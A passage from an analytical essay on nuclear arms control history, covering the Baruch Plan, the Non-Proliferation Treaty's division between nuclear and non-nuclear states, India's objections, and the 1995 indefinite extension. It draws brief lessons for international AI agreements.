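Baruch's most disputed change would have removed the veto over penalties for violating the atomic agreement. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, including one against itself. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

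Several Americans, Acheson among them, thought Baruch was wrong to make an issue of the veto. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they wished, even by declaring war, whether or not the violator had a veto. But the veto mattered more to a government that expected to be outvoted. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice.

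### The Soviet case for banning the bomb first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech by proposing a convention to outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons. Its parties would destroy their existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would work on compliance, both under a Security Council in which the veto still applied.

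The Soviet objection to the order of Baruch's stages was strong. A country without uranium cannot build a bomb, so control of raw materials would have stopped Soviet work near the beginning, while American plants went on producing. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States should be free to make bombs during most of the transition. If the Americans then declared the controls inadequate and left, they would have more bombs than before and would know where Soviet mines and plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace made the same point to Truman in July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its ore, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game.

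Baruch's survey was to cover the whole world, so the United States would also have had something to reveal. Groves had been secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of output. But disclosure was more dangerous for the Soviet Union, which had reason to fear that inspectors would find targets for a preventive attack. No rival of the United States had atomic bombs with which to attack Hanford.

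Gromyko repeated the complaint in February 1947 at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He said the American proposals postponed prohibition indefinitely and served to secure a monopoly for one country. He wanted an immediate ban, with work on control continuing afterwards. Since governments had outlawed gas and bacteriological warfare, he saw no reason they should not outlaw atomic weapons too.

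The United States replied that such a ban would reward whoever cheated. If it had destroyed its seven or so bombs within three months, any government that secretly built five would have had the only arsenal in the world, and without inspectors nobody would have known. Gromyko's penalties did not help, because each state would punish violators within its own borders, so a government that hid bombs would have had to prosecute itself. His comparison with gas was also weak, because the agreements he cited banned only its use. A country could keep gas to retaliate with, but a country that had destroyed its atomic bombs would have had none to use in retaliation.

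Baruch had anticipated the proposal in his speech. He said that simple renunciation had failed before, and that a country about to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". When Gromyko defended his convention in July, the Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens answered with a history of broken agreements, according to the press report *Soviet's Proposal*. The United States was demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it relied on the bomb to make up the difference. If it had destroyed its bombs first, the Soviet Union would have kept its advantage in troops with nothing to offset it.

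### The vote and what followed

At the end of December 1946, the commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union said it abstained because the proposal did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. Moscow had only one supporter among the other eleven members, which also showed why it valued the veto.

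The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, so the vote had no practical effect. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947 and took up a third in June 1948, but by then the debate was a formality (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*, 1948). The United States had 13 bombs by the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own a year later. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957 (LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*). Governments later settled for a treaty that divided states into nuclear and non-nuclear.

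### Whether another order could have worked

Baruch and Gromyko each proposed an order in which the other side took the early risk. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 20 to a state, but a collapse after its first concession would leave it 60 worse off. It should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of collapse is below 25 per cent. If the other side makes a concession at the same time, reducing the possible loss to 20, the state can accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. Simultaneous concessions therefore make an agreement possible between governments that trust each other less.

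American officials had considered something close to this. Bush's plan of November 1945 had strict stages, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last one. A State Department version the following month allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But domestic politics favored strict stages. When Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow that month, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to put them back.

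The most promising change would have been for the United States to stop making bombs when the survey of raw materials began. This would have answered *Pravda*'s complaint, and inspectors could have checked it fairly easily because everyone knew where the American plants were. The United States would have kept its existing bombs as insurance until inspection was working. Both countries would have paused during the transition, so the United States would have kept its lead but not extended it.

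A more gradual exchange, such as the United States giving up one bomb for each Soviet region opened to inspectors, would have been difficult because searching nine-tenths of a country does not rule out a hidden plant in the remaining tenth. The United States would have gained most of its reassurance at the end, while the Soviet Union would have exposed more sites at every step.

Knowledge was even harder to fit into a sequence of steps. Baruch thought that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, compared with twelve months or less for one that seized a working plant. Even after destroying all its bombs, the United States would therefore have been far closer than its rivals to having them again. Gromyko's convention addressed this only through the exchange of scientific information. The American plan, if completed, would have gone further, because the Authority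 would have received the know-how and spread its plants among countries. The Soviet sequence would have removed the American bombs sooner, but might have left more of the underlying lead in place.

### Inspection and the Soviet bomb programme

A fairer sequence would have met only one of the reasons for the Soviet refusal. Inspection was a separate problem, and the Soviet position on it moved, at least in public. In August 1946 Gromyko said that nobody questioned the need for some kind of control (Ashburton Guardian, *Atomic Energy Control*, 1946). In October Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that their case was weak because they appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The historian David Holloway describes this decision in the Wilson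 Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on documents from Stalin's papers.

Those bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin also opposed admitting foreign missions to the country, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. They doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Reordering the stages would not have removed that conflict, because inspectors would have had to see the same things whenever they came.

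Stalin had also decided to build a bomb, and he launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway finds no reason to infer from the careful Soviet diplomacy that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either. If Gromyko was right about that, a credible American offer might have changed Stalin's calculation, but there is little evidence that it would have.

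The Soviet complaint about the order of steps could still be sound even if Stalin would have refused a better order. Baruch was asking a trailing state to stop first and rely on a promise with no date, which is a clear case of the commitment problem. But it doesn't follow that fixing the order would have produced an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as a less ambitious Soviet Union or rough parity in both atomic and conventional forces. If they are right about parity, a fair order is hardest to find when one state is far ahead, which is also when the trailing state most needs one.

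Zaidi and Dafoe also caution against applying the case to AI without adjustment. Outsiders can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments, and controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupts few other industries. Additional nuclear weapons also add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, so a trailing state can catch up strategically with a smaller arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would similarly stop adding much strategic value.

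### Whether the offer was sincere

Historians disagree about whether the American government wanted its plan to succeed. Shane Maddock argues that Baruch may have designed it as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Gregg Herken, on whose history Zaidi and Dafoe rely most, gives more weight to Baruch's hawkish views and his vanity, including his refusal to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. By contrast, the preface to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control.

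Part of the disagreement is about whose motives count. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants believed in their plan. Baruch and his advisers would accept international control on their own terms but otherwise preferred no agreement, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. By mid-1946 the administration had largely given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet government was doing much the same. Historians believe the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept Gromyko's convention.

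## The division between nuclear and non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested atomic bombs. Governments gave up on abolishing the weapon and tried instead to stop more countries from getting it. The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text provided by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

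The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China first tested just over two years before that date, and India first tested more than seven years after it, in 1974. A state cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty by testing later. Amending the treaty requires the votes of all the nuclear-weapon states that belong to it, so any of the five can block a change to this rule.

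The treaty froze the number of states with nuclear weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had capped the fleets of the leading naval powers, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not cap the arsenals of the five nuclear states, so their lead over other states could keep growing.

### The exchange in Articles I to VI

Nuclear states promise under Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states to make them. They gave up little by this, since they had no wish to share the weapon. Non-nuclear states promise under Article II not to make or receive nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article III requires each non-nuclear state to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, under rules known as safeguards. It also bars every party from selling nuclear material or specialised equipment to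 a non-nuclear state unless the material is under safeguards.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Under Article V, non-nuclear states would share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research costs. Engineers then hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbours. Article VI requires every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament.

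The two sides' duties differ most in their precision. The original non-nuclear parties had 180 days to begin negotiating an inspection agreement and another eighteen months to bring it into force. The nuclear states had no deadline for disarmament, and no inspectors would check their progress. As in the Baruch Plan, the trailing states were to meet their obligations first and the leaders at some later time. The trailing states risked less than in 1946, however, because most of them were giving up weapons they had not tried to build, and because any party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

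The UN General Assembly had set a standard for this exchange in November 1965. Resolution 2028 called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and for a treaty that would be a step towards disarmament. It passed by 93 votes to none with 5 abstentions, according to *U.N. General Assembly Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1965). The Assembly endorsed the finished treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions, according to a note to the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). The IAEA's list of abstainers includes India, Brazil, Argentina and France. India and Brazil had co-sponsored Resolution 2028, so two of the states that had asked for a balance evidently did not think the treaty provided it.

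### What the non-nuclear states asked for

The main negotiations took place in Geneva, in an eighteen-nation disarmament committee that France boycotted. On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. They left the article on inspection blank because they had not yet agreed on it, and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The other members then asked for changes. *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a chapter in the UN's yearbook, summarises these requests. West Germany and Japan had no seat on the committee and pressed their views mainly through allies.

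| State | What it asked for | What the treaty provided |
|---|---|---|
| India | An end to the nuclear powers' production of weapons; security assurances; a right to make peaceful nuclear explosives | A duty to negotiate disarmament; no right to explosives |
| Sweden | Inspection of the nuclear powers' civil plants too, introduced gradually | Compulsory inspection for non-nuclear states only |
| Mexico | Articles, not just a preamble, on civil technology and disarmament talks | Articles IV and VI |
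| Romania | Specific steps to stop production and destroy stocks; a promise never to use nuclear weapons against members without them | Neither |
| Italy | A fixed term, renewed automatically except for states that gave notice | A 25-year term, then a majority vote on extension |
| West Germany | Protection for its nuclear industry and for the existing inspectors of Euratom, the European atomic agency | Joint inspection agreements, and a rule that inspection must not hamper development |
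| Japan | Inspection no stricter than Western Europe's, and equal access to civil technology | General assurances in Articles III and IV |

The non-nuclear states got much more when they asked for protection of their own civil industries than when they asked for limits on the nuclear powers' arsenals. Mexico's success with Article VI is a partial exception. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (2018), based on declassified American documents, traces the article to non-nuclear states' fear "of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The superpowers accepted Mexico's request for a commitment to negotiate, which left their programmes alone, but not the requests from India and Romania for production to stop.

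Non-nuclear states also wanted protection from the kind of weapons they were agreeing not to acquire. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain responded outside the treaty with Security Council Resolution 255 of June 1968. It recognised that a nuclear attack or threat against a non-nuclear state would require the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, to act immediately in accordance with the UN Charter. It also welcomed the intention of certain states to assist any treaty member attacked or threatened in this way.

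These assurances were weak. The Security Council already had a duty to respond to aggression, and a permanent member that attacked could still veto any response. Romania had asked the sponsors to promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the treaty, but none did. India worried most about the government in Beijing, which did not hold China's seat on the Council in 1968 but gained it, along with the veto, in 1971.

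Pakistan had wanted non-nuclear states to discuss such guarantees among themselves and with the nuclear powers. In December 1967 the General Assembly voted 110 to none to hold a conference for this purpose. It scheduled the conference for late August 1968, by which time the treaty had been open for signature for almost two months. It would have been fairer to hold the conference before the treaty's text was final.

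### India's objection

India's position in 1967 was more modest than the one it later became known for. Its delegates told the General Assembly that an acceptable treaty had to keep the existing nuclear powers from enlarging their stocks and prevent new ones from emerging. Such a treaty would still have left the United States with tens of thousands of warheads and India with none, so India was asking the leading states to join the freeze but not yet asking for equality.

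However, India also supported Brazil's claim to a right to make peaceful nuclear explosives. The same device could dig a harbour or destroy a city, so this right would have worked as a catch-up allowance, letting India learn to make bombs while the five nuclear powers halted production. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. The superpowers had good reason to refuse this part of the request, but they could still have agreed to halt their own production.

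The best-known statement of the objection is Jaswant Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, wrote it to defend India's five nuclear tests that May. He argued that if nuclear weapons make the five permanent members of the Security Council safer, those states cannot explain why the same weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands. He said India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all states.

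Singh's stronger point was that some states without nuclear weapons still benefit from them. The United States extends nuclear protection to its NATO allies and to Japan, South Korea and Australia. He described a zone of protection "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", with China as a nuclear power itself and only Africa and southern Asia left outside. On this view, the treaty asks much less of Germany than of India, although both would be non-nuclear states under it.

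India's location made the gap more serious. China attacked it in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and Indian leaders then sought international guarantees without success. Singh also accused China of helping Pakistan's weapons programme in violation of the treaty, and complained that nuclear powers that assist proliferation face no penalty. In his account, the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely finally made the situation intolerable, because it gave permanent approval to the five arsenals.

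Singh's argument from consistency is effective against a government that claims a special right to nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker argument for more states having them. Each new arsenal adds to the risk of accident, theft and war, even if its owner has as good a claim to it as any other state. In the 1980s, the political scientist Joseph Nye defended nuclear inequality partly on similar grounds.

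Others questioned whether the argument explained the tests. A critic in Himal Southasian wrote that better relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had made India militarily more secure than it was ten years earlier, and that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to a widespread public desire for international recognition. Singh denied that the tests were meant to win votes, arguing that a single small device would have been enough for that.

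But whether the treaty is unfair does not depend on India's motives. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald points out that states with no interest in building nuclear weapons regularly complain of unfairness too. She is answering conservative critics who dismiss such complaints as a cynical excuse for building bombs. Christopher Ford, a sceptic writing for the Hudson Institute, finds it notable that people argue about nuclear weapons in terms of fairness, because they have seldom done so with other technologies that only some countries had.

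### Restraint among neighbours

The best reply to India is that most non-nuclear states gained security from the treaty, because their neighbours gave up nuclear weapons too. Suppose a state would gain 10 units of security from having its own bomb and lose 8 for each rival that had one. If it has two rivals and all three states renounce the bomb, it gives up a gain of 10 but avoids a loss of 16. The existing nuclear powers may still threaten it, but they would do so without the treaty too.

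India's position was different because the treaty exempted China and so offered India restraint only from Pakistan. In the same example, India would give up 10 to avoid a loss of 8. The general defence of the treaty is therefore compatible with India's refusal. By the same reasoning, a guarantee against China that India could rely on might have changed the result.

The 1998 tests also showed a disadvantage of refusing the treaty. Pakistan tested its own nuclear weapons a little over two weeks after India did. Singh argued that Pakistan already had the capability, citing a 1987 interview with its chief nuclear scientist, Abdul Qadeer Khan. Even so, India now faced an openly nuclear-armed Pakistan, which made India's remaining advantage in conventional forces harder to use.

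Argentina and Brazil illustrate the benefit of mutual restraint. Both abstained from the 1968 vote on the treaty and stayed out of it for more than two decades, while each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. They agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants in 1991. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

### How far membership shows consent

About 190 states have joined the treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never have, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate. Craig and Ruzicka (2013) observe in *The Nonproliferation Complex* that supporters like to stress that no other arms control treaty has as many signatories. However, the number of members does not show why they joined.

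Many non-nuclear states joined under pressure from an ally. The *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* shows that in August 1967 the United States instructed its diplomats to present the draft to governments "at the highest level deemed appropriate" and ask for their support. The committee members that backed the draft without reservations were Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland, all allies of the United States or the Soviet Union, which had written it. South Korea ratified in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to abandon a secret weapons programme. But a nuclear power had also promised to defend these allies, so their consent rested partly on compensation that the treaty did not offer to everyone.

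Supplier controls added to the pressure. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. From 1992 its members generally sold reactors and fuel only to non-nuclear states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. A state outside the treaty therefore risked losing access to civil nuclear power even if it did not want a bomb. Buchanan and Keohane's doubts about weak states' consent to the World Trade Organization apply here too.

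States' long membership in the treaty is better evidence of their consent than their signatures. Members can withdraw on three months' notice, but in more than fifty years only North Korea has used that right. Some surely feared sanctions, but many must also have preferred the treaty to a world with more nuclear-armed neighbours. Finke adds that members accepted an unprecedented degree of control by an international body, which he attributes to their strong belief in the danger of nuclear war.

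To judge whether members accept the division itself, Tannenwald looks at what they refuse to do. Non-nuclear states that support the treaty have resisted tougher inspections, stricter rules on withdrawal, and plans for multinational control of nuclear fuel production. She finds strong evidence that they refuse because the burden would fall mostly on them, rather than because the measures would fail. A Brazilian delegate said that members should avoid any step that widened the imbalance between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Tannenwald concedes that security threats and commercial interests may also explain some of the resistance.

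She concludes that members accepted a temporary inequality. In her view, they can regard the treaty as just only while they expect the five nuclear states' privilege to end, even if the end is distant. Many now think the nuclear powers use the treaty to preserve their position. This belief erodes the treaty's legitimacy but doesn't necessarily cause any member to leave.

### Payment in civil technology

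Non-nuclear members received civil nuclear technology. Japan, Germany, Canada and South Korea built many power reactors, and South Korea later sold reactors to the United Arab Emirates. Tannenwald counts six non-nuclear members that enriched their own uranium in 2013: Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil, Argentina, Japan and Iran. Japan also reprocessed spent fuel to extract plutonium. The treaty was not the only cause, because President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme had begun spreading the technology in the 1950s. Members without the money or the electricity grid for a reactor gained much less.

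Article V promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but none of them ever received such an explosion under the treaty. These explosions proved to have few uses that justified the radioactive fallout.

The dispute over Article IV is about enrichment and reprocessing. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so suppliers have tried to stop more countries from building one. In an agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates permanently gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. Supporters of nonproliferation call this the "gold standard" for nuclear trade. Under related proposals, international fuel banks would guarantee reactor fuel to countries that do not make their own.

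South Korea refused to follow that standard. It wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, and in 2013 it postponed a new agreement with the United States because they could not agree on this. South Korean leaders thought it unfair that the United States accepted these activities in Japan and Europe but not in their country, which was also a close ally. Argentina had already announced it was reopening an enrichment plant, and President Cristina Kirchner said her country should never have given up the right to enrich uranium.

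Suppliers have a sound safety reason to restrict enrichment technology, but doing so reduces what non-nuclear states receive for a promise they have already kept. The treaty's text does not settle the dispute. Article IV protects the "production and use" of nuclear energy without mentioning enrichment, and makes the right conditional on the promise not to build weapons. Fuel banks could make up for the economic loss but not for the loss of independence, because a buyer still depends on its suppliers' goodwill.

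The American agreement with India did more damage to the exchange. In July 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civil nuclear trade, which the United States had refused to states outside the treaty for about thirty years. In return, India would separate its civil plants from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspection. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India an exception to its rules, even though India kept its nuclear weapons and remained free to make more.

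India had obtained the civil benefits of membership without renouncing nuclear weapons. Indian leaders saw this as correcting an old injustice, and Tannenwald finds their view partly justified, since the nuclear powers had often dismissed India's disarmament proposals. The exception also put more plants under inspection, which is why the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, supported it. But members that had given up nuclear weapons to get the same trade could reasonably ask what they had gained by doing so. Pakistan requested an identical exception. When it did not get one, it blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, citing the advantage that India would gain.

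### Payment in disarmament

The world had just under 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. For roughly the treaty's first fifteen years, then, the leading states continued the arms race they had promised to negotiate an end to. By the start of 2026 the total had fallen to about 12,187, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a reduction of about 83 per cent from the peak. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and most of the others were retired weapons awaiting dismantlement.

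The nuclear powers cite the large cuts in nuclear arsenals as evidence of good faith. Most of the cuts followed from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, so it is hard to say how much Article VI contributed. The cuts also changed little for a state with no nuclear weapons, because a few hundred warheads would be enough to destroy it.

Recent developments make the record look worse. SIPRI reported in June 2026 that all nine nuclear-armed states, including India, continued to modernise and enhance their arsenals in 2025. Singh wrote in 1998 that India would not engage in an arms race, but The Wire (2026) reports that SIPRI now lists 12 Indian warheads on missiles in peacetime.

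The nuclear powers answer that Article VI requires negotiations, and that they cannot disarm while other states may be building bombs in secret. An American official said in 2013 that slow disarmament would disappoint many countries but would not threaten the treaty, whereas an Iranian bomb would be an "existential threat" to it. This fairly describes the immediate danger but does not excuse the lack of any timetable. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised, unanimously according to Singh, that states are obliged to conclude negotiations on disarmament as well as hold them.

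Enforcement is also one-sided. The IAEA inspects non-nuclear members and can report violations to the Security Council, but no agency has a similar task for disarmament, and the nuclear powers have rejected proposals to create one. They accept inspections voluntarily, and only at a small fraction of their civil plants. Tannenwald suggests that gestures such as giving up modernisation or promising never to use nuclear weapons first may matter as much as further cuts, because they would show that the five nuclear powers do not intend to keep their arsenals forever.

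### The 2017 prohibition treaty

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. It bans all parties from possessing, testing or using nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state may join if it commits to destroying its weapons by a deadline, which the parties have set at ten years. The treaty thus gave its supporters the equal rule and the disarmament deadline that they had failed to get in the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

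No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, so the new treaty has not removed any warheads. It matters mainly as a judgment of how well Article VI has worked, and non-nuclear states disagreed on that judgment. Mexico, which had proposed the article in 1967, joined early. Germany, Italy and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection, did not join. Sweden voted for the text but later declined to sign it. This split supports Singh's claim that the more important division is between states with nuclear protection and states without it.

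India also stayed away. It had called for universal and non-discriminatory disarmament for decades, but it preferred talks that included the other nuclear-armed states. By then it also had an arsenal to protect. The states that did join remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still accepted its inspections, but they rejected the exemption for the five recognized nuclear states.

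## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term and the 1996 test ban

Article X(2) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty required the parties to meet 25 years after it came into force and decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for a limited time. At that meeting, in 1995, the non-nuclear states agreed to make the treaty permanent. The most concrete promise they received was a ban on nuclear tests. India then rejected the ban as another freeze that favoured the countries already ahead.

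### Why the treaty had a term

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty without a time limit, and neither the American draft of August 1965 nor their joint draft of 1967 had one. Italy led the opposition. In July 1967 its diplomats suggested letting any party leave after the first review conference, five years in. The American reply, recorded in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967), rested on what the diplomats called the "eight months pregnant" argument. The treaty would forbid making a bomb but not preparing to make one, so a member could lawfully run reactors and stockpile plutonium. If every member could leave after five years, some would use the time to prepare, and others would have to do the same in case their neighbours had. Finke raises a similar objection to fixed terms in an AI agreement,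 since developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the end of the term preparing to expand.

In October, Italy proposed a renewable term instead. Its delegate told the Geneva negotiators that "it is not the lot of man to pledge eternity" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting*, 1967). He compared unlimited duration to an iron corset that would burst as conditions changed. His amendment left the length of the term blank and required six months' notice from any party that wanted to leave when it ended.

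The compromise of 25 years gave Italy its term but not its exit. Italy wanted each state to decide for itself whether to stay. Under Article X(2), a majority decides for everyone, and a state that votes against an extension remains a party unless it invokes the separate clause on withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. The majority could choose among three options:

- an indefinite extension, with no later decision on duration;
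- one more fixed period, after which the treaty would end;
- a series of fixed periods, such as 25 years each, which could give the parties a chance to take stock between them.

The article did not provide for the possibility that no option would win a majority. In June 1988 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995. He called for a new treaty under which the nuclear states would eliminate their weapons by 2010 and the others would promise not to acquire any. Nigeria also spoke of expiry that year, and warned that some non-nuclear states might have no reason to support an extension without legally binding promises that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them.

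Graham took the opposite view in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989), arguing that the treaty would continue until a majority decided otherwise and that the conference could not attach new conditions without amending it. He was a lawyer for the American arms control agency and later led its campaign for indefinite extension, so he was not neutral. The correct reading determined who had leverage. If the treaty lapsed without a majority, its critics only had to withhold their votes, whereas on Graham's reading they had to assemble a majority of their own for a fixed term.

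### The bargain of 1995

The treaty had 178 parties when the conference opened in New York in April 1995, so a decision needed 90 votes. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks, found that 78 states explicitly supported indefinite extension in their statements. Another 18 gave no preference and ten proposed alternatives. Three opposed indefinite extension outright, and seven Arab states objected to making the treaty permanent while some states, chiefly Israel, had not joined.

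South Africa did most to turn this into an agreement. It had dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined the treaty in 1991, and it belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members supplied most of the opposition. At an earlier meeting it had suggested a rolling 25-year extension. According to the Acronym Institute, it could not win enough support for the idea within the movement and came under pressure from the United States and its allies. South Africa then supported indefinite extension, along with a set of principles by which the parties could judge each other's conduct. The PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, credits South Africa and Canada with bringing the two sides together.

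| Part of the bargain | What the parties agreed in May 1995 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The treaty continues indefinitely | No later vote on its duration |
| Principles and objectives | A test ban by the end of 1996, early completion of a ban on producing bomb material, and continued efforts to reduce arsenals | A test ban that has not come into force, no ban on bomb material, and large cuts followed by modernisation |
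| Stronger review process | Preparatory meetings before each five-yearly conference, and a closer look at whether members keep their promises | Regular meetings, but no agreed outcome in 2005, 2015, 2022 or 2026 |
| Middle East resolution | Support for a regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and a call for every state there to join the treaty | No zone, and Israel still outside the treaty |

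Canada had gathered more than 100 sponsors for indefinite extension, enough to win a vote. But the parties thought such an important decision should rest on consensus if possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. They therefore adopted, without a vote, a text recording that a majority supported indefinite extension. Opponents did not have to endorse the result, so the decision is weaker evidence of consent than a unanimous vote would have been.

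The Middle East resolution passed in the same way. The United States, Russia and Britain proposed it to replace a draft by 14 Arab states that would have put pressure on Israel. The Acronym Institute describes it as a watered-down version of that draft. The conference could not agree on a declaration about the previous five years, because the nuclear states wanted approval for their progress on disarmament and other states refused. So the non-nuclear states extended the treaty without agreeing that the nuclear states had kept their side of it.

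### How much leverage the extension cost

After the treaty was extended indefinitely in May 1995, the nuclear states no longer needed the other members' agreement by a known date. The non-nuclear states also gave up the only important decision that a majority of them could impose, because an amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear states and the review conferences work by consensus. Under the rolling extension that South Africa first favoured, the next decision would have come in 2020.

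Threatening to refuse an extension was risky, however, for most non-nuclear states, because they valued the restraint of their neighbours. Suppose the treaty is worth 8 to such a state and further disarmament would be worth 3. Holding out makes sense only if the state thinks the chance of the treaty collapsing is below 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent. If the treaty is worth only 2 to it, the state can accept a risk of up to 60 per cent. The governments that the treaty protected least, such as the Arab states facing Israel, therefore had the most reason to hold out, but there were too few of them to decide the matter.

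The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, thought that the stronger review process could replace the lost leverage. In a passage that opens the assessment in the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), he said that "rigorous accountability" should allow the parties to hold the nuclear states to their duty to negotiate disarmament.

For a few years he seemed to be right. The test ban opened for signature on schedule in 1996, although the extension was already secure. In 2000 the nuclear states made an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and accepted thirteen practical steps, more than they had conceded in 1995. But the United States soon abandoned several of those steps, and the 2005 conference failed. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the 2010 conference was the last to agree on a substantive document.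 Du Preez, writing 26 years after the extension in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, judged that members were at least as divided as in 1995.

The 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May, the third in a row without an agreed outcome. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft document forward. When he asked members to agree at least on a procedural step to strengthen the reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament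 looks even further away* (2026).

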